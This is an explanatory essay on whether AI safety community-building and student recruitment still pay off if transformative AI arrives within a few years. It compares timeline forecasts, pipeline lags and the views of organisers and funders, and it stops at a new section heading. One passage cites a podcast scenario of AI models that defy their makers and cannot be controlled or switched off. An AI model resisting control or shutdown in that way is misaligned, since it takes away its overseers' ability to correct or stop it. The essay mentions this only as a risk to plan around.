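# Whether community-building and outreach help AI safety if transformative AI arrives soon

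## What the disagreement is about

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. People in the field test AI systems for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make them do what their designers intend, and work on laws, standards and international agreements for the companies that build them. They also spend part of the field's time and money recruiting students and professionals and preparing them to be useful, which can take years. Many people in AI safety expect AI that could change the course of civilisation to arrive within a few years, and they disagree about whether recruiting still makes sense if they are right.

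A researcher planning her year in early 2027 could do research and have results by December, or she could run an AI safety group at a university, with weekly readings, visiting speakers and small projects for the students who stay. Such reading groups can attract dozens of participants, according to *AI safety university groups*, a post that encourages people to start them. If three of her students eventually made careers in AI safety, they would do far more work than she could in a year. But a nineteen-year-old has to finish a degree and learn the field first. The students may have most of a decade's work behind them if the decisive developments in AI come in 2040, but they will mostly not be ready to contribute if those developments come in 2029.

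### Field-building and direct work

If the researcher runs the group, she gives up a year of direct work, meaning research, policy, engineering or communication that itself aims to reduce the risk from AI. Running the group is field-building, which includes community-building (creating and maintaining the groups, events and networks through which people enter the field and stay in it), outreach (introducing AI risk to people who do not yet work on it) and training. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, calls all of this capacity-building.

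80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists many forms of field-building. 80,000 Hours advises people on their careers and is itself a field-building organisation, so its enthusiasm for the work needs some discounting. Student groups such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team introduce undergraduates and graduate students to the subject, and BlueDot Impact runs courses. Fellowships go further. MATS gives aspiring researchers a mentor and a project, the policy institute IAPS runs a three-month programme for people who want policy roles, and the Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists and supports them while they work in professional newsrooms. People meet collaborators and hear of jobs at conferences such as The Curve and in shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley. Writing and video reach the largest audiences and are often a person's first contact with the topic. Career advisers help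 people who are already interested to find a role, and grantmakers fund much of the rest.

Community-building and outreach overlap with direct work. An academic who spends most of the week on research may still train dozens of students. 80,000 Hours points to SB-1047, a proposed AI law, which probably also introduced many policymakers to the core questions of AI governance. The researcher in the example could combine the two on a small scale by running a reading group on papers she meant to read anyway, but she cannot do both full-time in the same year.

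These activities also reach people at very different stages. A video may reach someone who has never thought about AI risk, while research fellows can usually write code and read papers before they start. The pipeline is the sequence of steps from first contact to useful direct work, and the lag is the time from first contact to the first useful contribution.

The lag between outreach and research can be long. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes the career of Marius Hobbhahn, who was given a book on superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, and began safety research on the side in 2022, about seven years after receiving the book. He went through MATS in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for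 deceptive behaviour. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an organiser at the University of Chicago gives a shorter estimate. Going from being "very junior" to working at an organisation that does good research probably takes three years or more, and the university group saves a student about one year of that. Both figures depend on which milestone one counts to, since a student may do something useful well before getting a job.

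### Transformative AI and the deadline

If community-building and outreach take four years to produce results, the delay matters little with twenty years to work in, but the results come too late if there are only three. The argument therefore depends on a deadline for results, which people in the field usually tie to the arrival of some kind of AI. They use several names for that AI (artificial general intelligence or AGI, human-level AI, superintelligence) and mean different things by each.

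In the March 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, defines transformative AI by its effects on the world. It is AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were not ours, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He does not insist on this exact list. He chose the threshold with planning in mind, because plans that mature after it are likely to be severely disrupted and most people would want theirs to produce results earlier. AGI would be a less useful threshold, since some writers already apply the term to present systems and no deadline for such plans has visibly passed.

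Ord told Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the most important role such dates play in people's thinking is to answer the question "what's the deadline for getting impact done by?" The deadline is the date after which a person's work can no longer affect how the arrival of transformative AI goes.

If the deadline is *D* years away, a newcomer with a lag of *L* years has *D* − *L* years to do useful work, or none if *L* is larger than *D*, while a researcher who is already useful has all *D* years. With a lag of four years, a student who starts in early 2027 has no time for useful work before a deadline in early 2030, one year before a deadline in early 2032, and nine years before a deadline in early 2040.

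The deadline may also differ between kinds of work. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, a guide for student organisers, sets it at the point where AI could do 99% of the jobs that people currently do entirely remotely. Its author expects that by then AI systems will do the safety research and human researchers will be largely obsolete. That could happen some time before the world looks transformed. People who draft legislation or explain AI risk to the public might have a later deadline than those who run experiments.

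### Why a median date is not a prediction

Nobody knows *D*. A person's AI timelines are their probability distribution over the date when transformative AI, or some other stated milestone, arrives. In conversation, people usually give a single year, most often the median, which is the date with half of the probability before it and half after. Someone whose median is 2032 thinks transformative AI is as likely to arrive later as by then, so they would not be proved wrong if it still hadn't arrived by the end of 2033.

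The gap between a median and a prediction is wide because these distributions have a long right tail. AI can arrive many decades later than expected, but at most a few years earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is among the best-known advocates of early dates. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance of arrival after 2050.

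A project that will produce results in early 2033 still has about a 37% chance of being in time on Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord divides it up by US presidential terms, even though it would look like wasted effort against a single predicted date of 2030. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, but that doesn't justify relaxing for a decade, because in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) he says that he cannot rule out arrival within nine months.

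Ord also distrusts single years because of how the public interprets them. He suspects that most people treat a named year as the date after which they can complain that the event has not happened, rather than as a median, as academics may hope. He expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a forecast when its writers had meant it as an illustration.

### How "short" came to mean a few years

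People in AI safety have long argued about timelines, but for most of that time the argument gave them no reason to doubt the value of recruiting students. The words "short" and "long" meant something different then. Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled in an April essay that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines thought extremely advanced AI might come within our lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing at once because the preparations could themselves take decades. Their opponents saw no sign that such AI would arrive in the next 30 years or so and thought preparing for it was a waste of time. As late as 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

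People with short timelines now place much of their probability for transformative AI within about five years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Many proponents of long timelines, Ord notes, now speak of human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, a range that used to count as short.

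The change is large for field-building. Under the old short timelines, a first-year student who joined a university group could finish a doctorate years before transformative AI was expected, so organisers did not need to ask whether their members would be ready in time. Under the new timelines, they have to ask this about nearly every undergraduate.

The shift has taken place within a fairly small circle. One reader of Toner's essay replied that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed at the idea that AI might soon replace them. *A personal letter on transformative AI* takes seriously the prospect of decades of scientific progress in months or years, but concedes that such views are not mainstream.

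Opinion inside the circle has also changed direction repeatedly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes how the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, led people early in 2025 to expect transformative AI much sooner. By the second half of the year, it was clear that the models' gains in mathematics and coding did not carry over to messier tasks, and people came to expect it even later than they had originally. Then AI agents became good at long programming jobs, and expected timelines shortened again. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin calls his account of the 2025 retreat perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published. An organiser who based her plans on prevailing opinion would have reversed them twice before her first-year members finished their second year.

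### Three positions

Sceptics of recruitment believe that most students who start now will become useful only after transformative AI arrives, so people who can already do direct work should do that instead of recruiting. The guide for student organisers partly agrees. It warns that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline" and tells people who do impactful research not to trade it for more organising, but it still recommends keeping the groups alive and favouring members who could contribute within two or three years.

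Ord thinks that because it is so uncertain when transformative AI will arrive, the field should keep some of its effort in projects that take five years or more to produce results, including training promising students.

Bergal disputes the sceptics' premise about delay. When a reader raised timelines, Bergal replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work less than a year after first getting involved.

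These positions can overlap. Someone might think the typical undergraduate takes too long but the typical mid-career engineer does not, or accept Ord's uncertainty and still prefer research this year. The positions differ on five points.

1. How long is the lag, for which people, and up to what kind of contribution? Three years to a research job and one year to a useful piece of work could both be true of the same student.

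2. How much probability belongs to each possible deadline? The answer fixes how often a recruit with a given lag will be ready in time.

3. Does effort count for more if AI comes early or if it comes late? This is a question about leverage, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if AI arrives at a stated time, leaving aside how probable that time is. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* agrees with much of Ord's essay and still thinks that most people should concentrate on early arrival, on the ground that leverage is greater there.

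4. What will be left for new people to do as AI systems take over more of the research? If the systems improve faster than the students learn, a student could complete the pipeline on schedule and find no work at the end of it. Policy and public communication may be less exposed to this than technical research.

5. What is a recruit worth, compared with the direct work that the recruiter gave up? Here one needs the counterfactual effect of the group, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. A student who would have found the field a year later on her own adds one year to the group's account, and the researcher has to set that against whatever she would have discovered in 2027.

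## The case that recruiting students comes too late

A sceptic would say that the researcher planning her work for 2027 should do the research herself, because any students she recruits would be ready too late to help. This argument has four premises.

1. A student who joins a group now does nothing useful for AI safety until some years later.
2. Work that people do after the deadline counts for nothing.
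3. The deadline will probably come before students who join now are ready.
4. The organiser could spend the same time on direct work that has results before the deadline.

Late work counts for nothing by the definition of the deadline. The other premises are empirical. Researchers can find out how long students take and estimate what organisers would otherwise have achieved, and the date of AI's arrival will eventually be known. The sceptic needs the claim about the organiser's time as much as the claims about dates, because an organiser with nothing better to do would lose nothing by recruiting students who will probably be late.

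### How near the deadline is

The deadline might fall later for policy work than for research, but the premise that is true by definition doesn't settle how much later. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which he calls AGI, and AI that actually does half of them. The "diffusion gap" is the time between the two, when companies and governments deal with regulation and fit the systems to particular jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Someone who drafts AI legislation might therefore stay useful for years after AI could in principle replace her. Safety researchers have less reason to count on the gap, since they work in or near the companies that build the systems and will probably adopt them early.

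The deadline could also come while people still have their jobs. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from November 2026, Luisa Rodriguez describes a "point of no return" at which AI companies have models that are smarter than people in every way, do not do what people want, and cannot be controlled or switched off. She thinks this could happen within 12 to 18 months. 2027 could then be the last year when anyone except the top executives of the top AI companies can make a difference. She cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a sign of how opinion is moving. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but more recently he suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months.

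If Rodriguez's fear comes true, hardly any first-year student who joins a group now will be ready in time. She allows that there may be more time, and Alexander's forecast leaves a good deal more. He gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A student who starts in early 2027 and takes five years would be ready in early 2032, which on Alexander's figures is more likely than not to be before AGI. Whether AGI would arrive before new students are ready therefore depends on which of these two well-informed people's dates we use.

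Organisers who act on a near date also risk being wrong about it. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* relied partly on a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo made in early 2025, which put 19% of the probability on 2025 and another 19% on 2026. Those two years are nearly over, and people still do the safety research. This is only weak evidence against the forecaster, since he gave the two years a combined probability of 38%, but an organiser who had closed her group because of the forecast would have missed two intakes of students.

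### Nineteen years, or five

Chris Leong, who works on building the AI safety community, gave an example in 2022 of how the delays add up. An organiser spends two years developing a programme and two years scaling it up, then runs it for five. The members take five years to become capable and then do five years of research. The whole process takes nineteen years, so if it began in 2022 it would end in 2041.

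Nineteen years is the wrong figure to compare with a deadline, though, because it runs until the last members have finished their five years of research and the full benefit has arrived. If the organiser lets a few people join an early version of the programme at the start, they could be capable after about five years and would finish their own five years of research nearly a decade before Leong's nineteen years are up.

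The table shows the share of members' research that would be finished before the deadline if the programme takes in people at a steady rate during its five full-scale years. It excludes the few who join earlier and counts only the five years of research that Leong allows each member. An organiser today can avoid much of the four years of preparation, because many groups already exist and the guide for student organisers recommends reusing curricula from BlueDot Impact and from ARENA, a training programme for technical researchers. The table therefore covers both a new programme and one already running at full scale.

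| Deadline, in years from the start | New programme | Programme already running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 18% |
| 10 | 2% | 50% |
| 15 | 68% | 100% |

This largely supports the sceptics. The first members are capable long before year nineteen, but most of the research still comes late, and a new programme with ten years left produces almost nothing. An existing programme produces far more in the same ten years. With five years left, neither produces anything, because even the existing programme's first members are only just becoming capable when time runs out.

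Thomas Woodside reached the same conclusion in his reply to Leong. He argued that if AGI were five years away, building a movement among undergraduates would not matter at all, but he made an exception for executives, officials and established researchers. They already have the skills or authority that a student would spend most of those five years acquiring, so a recruiter only has to persuade them that AI risk deserves their attention. Once convinced, an official might change a draft rule within weeks.

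"Not at all" is too strong unless the members need all five years. If they need only three, the low end of the University of Chicago organiser's estimate, the first of them would have up to two years of work before Woodside's deadline. Two years of work from a handful of junior researchers would have some value, but far less than the careers that usually justify a student group.

Coefficient Giving is now funding outreach to an audience that Woodside would have exempted. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that Coefficient Giving is planning for short timelines specifically, and describes an initial $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Like a student group, the institute will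 recruit newcomers, but these newcomers finished their training long ago. It is still unknown whether they can turn to useful safety research quickly.

### A comparison between dates

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note Forethought published in January 2026, takes a milder view than Woodside's. It compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It rates outreach to high-school and college students as "much less valuable" if the date is 2027 than if it is either of the others. A student who first heard of AI risk when the note came out would have less than two years before the earliest date and almost ten before the middle one.

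The judgement is plausible, but it is an opinion. Forethought offers it as one example of a strategy that takes a long time to produce results, does not quantify "much less", and describes the note as rough. Forethought is also comparing scenarios. Outreach to students could be worth very little if transformative AI arrives in 2027 and a great deal if it arrives in 2035, so an organiser would still have to judge how probable each date is before deciding whether to run her group.

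A sceptic might answer that the organiser should work as if AI will come early and go back to recruiting if it does not. The same note gives a reason to doubt this: some work for later dates cannot be put off without loss. Suppose members take four years to become useful and the organiser closes her group in 2027. If she reopened it in 2030 because AI had been slow to arrive, her first new members would be ready in 2034 instead of 2031. She would have lost three years of their work in the case where there was time to use it. The people with short timelines in Toner's account wanted to start early for the same reason.

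One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, who expects AI to surpass top human experts in 2028, would already give lower priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. The commenter's main reason, separate from the argument about delay, is that many newcomers may never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Bergal thinks short timelines count somewhat against work with much younger people, such as high-school students, but that most other field-building still looks very good even if AI arrives very soon.

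### What the organiser gives up

The sceptic is mainly concerned with the time that recruiting takes from organisers. Forethought expects that if AI comes soon, capable people will be scarcer than money, because there will be little time to train new researchers and bring them into projects. A trained researcher's year is then especially hard to replace, and spending it on a student group means giving up a lot of other work.

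The guide for student organisers argues that organisers' time is valuable, even though they are often still learning the field themselves, because the most impactful careers to come out of university groups have often been those of the organisers. If that is right, evenings spent booking rooms may take up the time of the group's most promising member. But the same pattern would appear if organising were good training, or if it introduced organisers to people who later hired them, and in either case the evenings were not wasted.

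One commenter on the guide started an AI safety club in college and regrets much of the time it took, because that time could have gone into gaining skills and experience for direct work. The commenter estimates that their direct work has since had significantly more impact than their field-building. This is one person's judgement, and a club's founder cannot easily know what its members went on to do or would have done without it. Still, it is the kind of evidence one would expect if the sceptics were right about organisers.

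A similar regret has little to do with timelines. In a comment on *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent computer science graduate in Canada calls their time in a university AI club "mostly a mistake". Most members had apparently already made up their minds about AI and saw machine learning as a useful career skill. Trying to recruit people who do not want to be recruited would be a waste of effort even if transformative AI were fifty years away. Promoting PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, would also have been outreach, but to a different audience, and the graduate now thinks it might have been a better use of the time.

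The objection about time mostly doesn't apply to small efforts. The essay itself, by a recent Harvard graduate, describes a quick message urging a friend to apply to MATS as among "the most impactful 10 seconds of my life". Ten seconds of recruiting displaces almost no research, so the sceptical argument applies mainly to people who organise full-time or nearly full-time and could use those hours for something else.

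### People who changed course

According to *Claire Zabel*, a Coefficient Giving staff page, Zabel ran the organization's capacity-building team for global catastrophic risks from 2018 to 2024 and now leads a team for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. The page doesn't include a reason for the move, so it doesn't show that she left field-building because of short timelines. Her advice is better evidence of what she thinks. Rodriguez reports that Zabel believes most people should be influencing AI companies, influencing policy that can move very fast, or doing safety research that produces useful results quickly, a list that doesn't include recruiting students.

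Her employer still funds field-building, however. Bergal writes that the capacity-building team has 11 staff, about a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers, and that it gave away more than $150 million in 2025. A funder that plans for short timelines and still spends this much evidently does not think that all recruitment comes too late. Bergal works on that team, though, so she has an interest in defending its value.

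Some students have applied the sceptics' reasoning to their own degrees. Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and has since left. She told Forbes that she was "concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, which relays the interview, reports that she has taken a technical writing job at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and does not plan to return.

Over three years, the Harvard graduate saw about 10 students in Boston drop out or take leave because of AGI, from a local community in which more than 100 students were considering work on AI safety. The graduate's own median estimate of the time until AGI fell from 20 years in the first year of college to 3 in the last, and has since risen to 5. The graduate reasons that each difficult course takes up whole percentage points of a career expected to last less than a decade. The graduate therefore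 designed a major with few time-consuming requirements and spent the hours saved on supervised AI safety research, field-building and part-time jobs.

These choices show how strongly some students believe the deadline is near, but they aren't evidence that it is. They are more relevant to the delay between a student's first meeting and first job, because much of that time goes into a degree and a student in a hurry can cut some of it. But the Harvard graduate now regrets skipping somewhat more advanced statistics, which current work sometimes requires, and advises friends to drop out only if they have a full-time role or a place in a research programme.

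The graduate accepts that AGI is probably only a few years away but, unlike the sceptics, still thinks that creating an environment in which students help each other is among the most impactful things current students could do. Friends in the Boston group kept one another working towards shared goals and helped one another get jobs. The people who benefited were often already committed to AI safety, so much of the value came from keeping them on course and getting them into work sooner.

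### How far the argument reaches

If all four premises are true of a particular organiser, she should stop recruiting students. She can do useful research now and is confident that transformative AI will arrive before any of her students are ready, so she would be giving up research that might help for recruiting that almost certainly won't. Some organisers are probably in this position.

The argument about students has much less force against recruiting people who can be useful quickly. Rodriguez describes Zabel's example of a person who needs three months to learn the field, find a role and get up to speed. If only one year is left, that person has nine useful months, and each month of delay loses more than 10% of them. Rodriguez presents this as a reason to switch careers immediately. She thinks 2027 may be the last year that matters, and her episode is itself outreach, addressed largely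 to people who already have careers. She discloses that Coefficient Giving, where Zabel works, is one of the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours. The calculation holds regardless of that connection, provided that three months is realistic.

Uncertainty about the date is a bigger problem for the sceptics, because recruiting students can be worthwhile even if they will probably be ready too late. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that the deadline will come before her three students are ready, and that otherwise each of them will have five years to work. She can expect 4.5 years of work on average (30% of fifteen) in return for the one year she gives up, so recruiting them still looks like the better choice.

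A sceptic can reverse that result by arguing that the students' years are worth less than hers. If two of the three would have entered the field anyway, the expected gain falls to 1.5 years. If a beginner's year is also worth half of one of hers, the gain falls to 0.75, less than she gave up. A sceptic who is 95% sure that the students will arrive too late gets the same 0.75 without either deduction.

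## The case for recruitment that takes five to eight years to pay off

The researcher's figures showed that recruiting students can be the better choice even if they will probably be ready too late. Toby Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* makes a similar case for projects that take five years or more, such as training students, founding an organisation, finishing a doctorate or building a movement.

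### From disagreement to a plan

Ord begins by noting how much well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Someone who is sure of a narrow range of years must believe that nearly everyone outside it is mistaken. Ord objects that when equally capable people disagree, the other person sees things more clearly half the time. Forecasters also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

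Individual experts are unsure as well. Ord reproduces leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, and each has a gap of at least 50 years between a 10% chance of transformative AI and a 90% chance. His own forecast gives a 10% chance within three years and a 90% chance within a hundred.

The weaker part of Ord's argument is its appeal to disagreement among equally credible experts. A forecaster with better evidence than others needn't give their forecasts equal weight, and some of the gap between Amodei's and Erdil's dates exists because they were predicting different things. But Ord's conclusion holds without this appeal, because even someone who relied only on Kokotajlo's forecast would have to plan for transformative AI arriving in 2028 and for it arriving after 2050.

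Those futures call for different preparations. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects much the same politicians, companies and technologies as today. By 2035, the United States would have held two more presidential elections, a burst bubble might have removed today's leading AI companies, and unemployment caused by AI might have reached double digits and made much stricter regulation possible. A field made up only of people who know today's models and officials would be poorly prepared for that world. Ord therefore wants the field to pursue some slow projects alongside its quick ones. He suspects it already focuses too much on early arrival, though he admits he doesn't know everything it is working on.

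### What a five-year wait costs

Ord gives the example of writing a book. The author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for it to appear and then wait another year or more for it to influence anyone, which takes about five years in all. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he believed there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight, although he accepts a 1 in 5 chance that he would regret writing one.

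A slow project that keeps 80% of its value still beats a quick alternative if it was originally more than 25% better. Ord also allows that direct work may be worth more now, while few people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. Taking both into account, he guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off would still find it the best option about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. He has no data for this guess, and it only partly supports slow projects, since the person should change plans in the other half of cases.

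The timing of the benefits also differs between a student and a book. Ord reaches 80% by treating the book's value as if it all arrived after five years. A student who becomes useful after five years works over the years that follow, and each year is more likely than the last to come after transformative AI arrives. If a student is ready in 2031, Ord's median of 2038 gives only an even chance that their work will still be in time seven years into the job. Recruiting that student for the sake of a long career therefore loses more than a fifth of its value.

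### How the wait comes to five to eight years

A doctorate accounts for most of the five to eight years. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, estimate that it typically takes around five years to become a research lead, someone who comes up with research ideas, picks out the good ones and decides what to do about the results. They recommend a doctorate over independent research mainly because an experienced supervisor can often tell a beginner within a week whether an idea is any good, while testing it can take six months.

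If the five years start at graduation, a student about to finish a first degree would be ready in five years and one with three years left would be ready in eight. The range could easily be wider, since *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* puts a doctorate at three to seven years depending on the country. Gleave and colleagues consider the route unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much stronger if it is ten years away, because a research lead would then have about five years to contribute.

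They don't recommend a doctorate to everyone. They think a strong engineer learns faster on a good team, and that many jobs in communications, operations and field-building hardly need a doctorate. The case for waiting five to eight years therefore depends on research leads being scarce enough to justify the wait. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Alex Lawsen (2023) argues that research leads might become more valuable because the field has grown mostly by adding junior people, who need somebody to direct them.

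Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, also argues that doctoral students can contribute before they finish. He compares a doctorate to an entry-level research job and mentions Collin Burns, who published a notable paper in his second year. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that a student who comes to expect transformative AI sooner can leave for a more influential job before finishing, though this may upset their supervisor.

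### Growth that compounds

Some slow projects grow faster as they get larger, because the people they recruit go on to recruit others. As a graduate student, Ord decided to give away much of his income over his career to help people in the poorest countries. In 2009, he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can to help other people do the same, and more than 10,000 have since joined. Ord credits them with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

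Growing from two founders to 10,000 members took 17 years, however. At a steady growth rate, the membership would have reached about 25 after five years and about 110 after eight. Real organisations grow less evenly, but this example supports a five-year plan less than a seventeen-year one, because most of the benefit from compounding comes in the later years, which an early deadline would cut off.

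Ord's example from AI is the field of AI governance, which took about ten years to develop. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Ten years is longer than the five-to-eight-year routes, but a few early members could have been advising officials well before the field reached its present size.

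The same process happens on a small scale in student groups. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, written by the organisers of Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, estimates that over 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members came through its introductory course. In 2024–25 the course had 16 classes of six to eight students, or roughly 100 to 130 people. Fewer than 20% of participants become engaged members, so that year's course would have produced about 25 at most. Some of those members teach the next intake. But student organisers graduate, so some of each year's recruits only replace those who leave.

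In one reply to Lawsen, the writer assumes that the AI safety community will still be growing by a compounding 10 to 20% a year when the danger arrives. A year of community-building would then be worth 10 to 20% more for each year earlier it was done. The writer meant this as a reason for urgency and a warning against long preparation. It supports starting a group now, but it counts against advising every member to train for six years before recruiting or teaching anyone else.

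### From a few dozen people to a thousand

80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full-time on the risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. It puts the growth at 3,000% in eight years, which is more than 50% a year.

It is much less certain how fast the field has grown than that it has grown. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) cites a count by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, of about 30 technical researchers in 2017 and about 100 in 2022, or growth of roughly 27% a year. The figure of a thousand for 2025 includes people in policy and other non-technical work, so comparing it with Todd's 30 exaggerates the growth. Even counts for about the same date differ widely. In early 2023, 80,000 Hours put the field at around 400 people. Three quarters of them were in technical research,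 which is three times Todd's count for 2022. It also gave a range of 200 to 1,000, according to *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI*.

The share of the growth that came from recruitment is even harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours credits part of the growth to the surge of interest that followed large language models, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate field-building. It cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a particular field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path. Coefficient Giving funds many such projects and 80,000 Hours runs some, so both have reason to welcome the result. The survey also covered only people who had entered the field, and they couldn't know whether they would have done so anyway.

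### People who were ready in 2022

On one account of AI safety's history, the most important recruiting happened before there was much for recruits to do. Books and essays made the case for AI safety before 2016. Over the next five or six years, university groups, courses and the first research organisations gave people skills and contacts, even though much of their work at the time may have had little direct effect. As AI gained wide attention from 2022 and useful jobs multiplied, these people could fill them and train others.

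Marius Hobbhahn fits this account well. He took seven years to get from a book on superintelligence to safety research, so a recruiter who checked on him after five years would have found no safety research. He then went through MATS, a programme that began as a part-time project run by Stanford students, according to 80,000 Hours. Slow recruitment produced both the researcher and the programme that helped train him.

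But we know about Hobbhahn because he stayed. Nobody has published a comparable history of the people who received the same book and lost interest, or of the student projects that closed after a year. At Georgia Tech, more than four in five students who take the introductory course don't become engaged members of the group. To learn how often early recruitment succeeds, a researcher would have to follow everyone who joined a group in, say, 2016, including those who left. It would also help to know how quickly people who became interested only after ChatGPT's release learned to do the same jobs. If most of them needed only a year, the long preparation of the earlier recruits mattered less than the account suggests.

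It was also partly luck that transformative AI didn't arrive sooner. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close. He is now glad he did, since he often meets people who say it inspired them to work on the largest risks. Having had enough time doesn't show that the odds were good when he started. If AI had transformed the world in 2019, the people who had spent the 2010s recruiting students would look imprudent, even if they had judged the probabilities correctly.

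A recruit in 2027 will also join a much larger field than the early recruits did. When the field had only a few dozen people, one more capable person made a large difference. 80,000 Hours reports that the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation expect programmes to train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 alone. The early recruits show that a seven-year route can succeed, but an additional student today would probably add less than they did.

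### University groups that plan for five years or more

Georgia Tech's organisers have moved away from recruitment that takes years to pay off, partly because of AI timelines. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, they say that a good first-year student needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for industry, while most graduate students only have to redirect their research. They planned to spend less time training new undergraduates, who they thought would soon get those skills elsewhere, and more time on graduate students and university decision-makers.

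The University of Chicago organiser replied in defence of undergraduates. The organiser accepts that three years or more of preparation is too long if AI arrives on the schedule in *AI 2027*, but thinks a university group should plan for having at least five years left, because it can achieve far more in that case. The organiser adds that the students who most want to make a difference before an early arrival tend to drop out, as three at Chicago had done, so it makes sense for those who stay to think about the longer timeline.

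In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney also warns against putting off community-building until AI turns out to be slow, because it needs years of continuous effort that nobody can compress at the end. But he finds the reasons for concentrating on early arrival slightly stronger overall, and suggests planning around the date by which transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving. On Ord's figures, that date falls somewhere between 2031 and 2038. A five-year route that starts in early 2027 would end in early 2032, so it might well fit even Delaney's more urgent advice, but an eight-year route would be more doubtful.

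Another defence of slow work applies regardless of when transformative AI arrives. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that if no available approach can reduce the danger in the near term, quick work is useless, so researchers should recruit and build for the long term even if they will probably run out of time. The conclusion follows, but few people in the field would accept the premise. The researcher with a year to spend in 2027 believes that her research could help, and so do the sceptics who want her to do it.

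### Choosing a convenient date

Organisers may favour slow plans because those plans suit them. Someone who already runs a student group, or already wanted to do a doctorate, has a motive to believe there is time for it. She can even justify carrying on despite an early deadline by telling herself that she could do nothing useful if AI came soon, so she may as well prepare for it to come late. The Chicago organiser admits to being "quite biased", gives early arrival a much lower probability than most other organisers do, and suspects that this is why arguments for longer plans come so readily to mind. The admission is a good reason to check those arguments against somebody else's forecast, though it doesn't refute them.

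Ord worries that his own essay could be misused in a similar way, by a government minister who hears that experts disagree and simply picks the most convenient date. He compares this to a mayor who learns that there is a 20% chance that the volcano beside the town will erupt next year, and who carries on as if it won't because experts consider that outcome credible too. Waiting for the experts to agree would be no better, since they may not agree until the eruption has started. Given the uncertainty, the mayor has to prepare for every outcome that the experts take seriously.

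For an organiser, this means lowering the value of her plan to account for the chance that transformative AI arrives early, as Ord does when he takes a fifth off the value of his book. She then has to compare the plan with the best quick work she could do instead, including work she would enjoy less. Ord guesses that timing should overturn about half of the slow plans that would otherwise rank first. If an organiser considers many such plans and never drops one because of timing, she is probably assuming whatever arrival date suits her.

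## The case that newcomers contribute within a year or two

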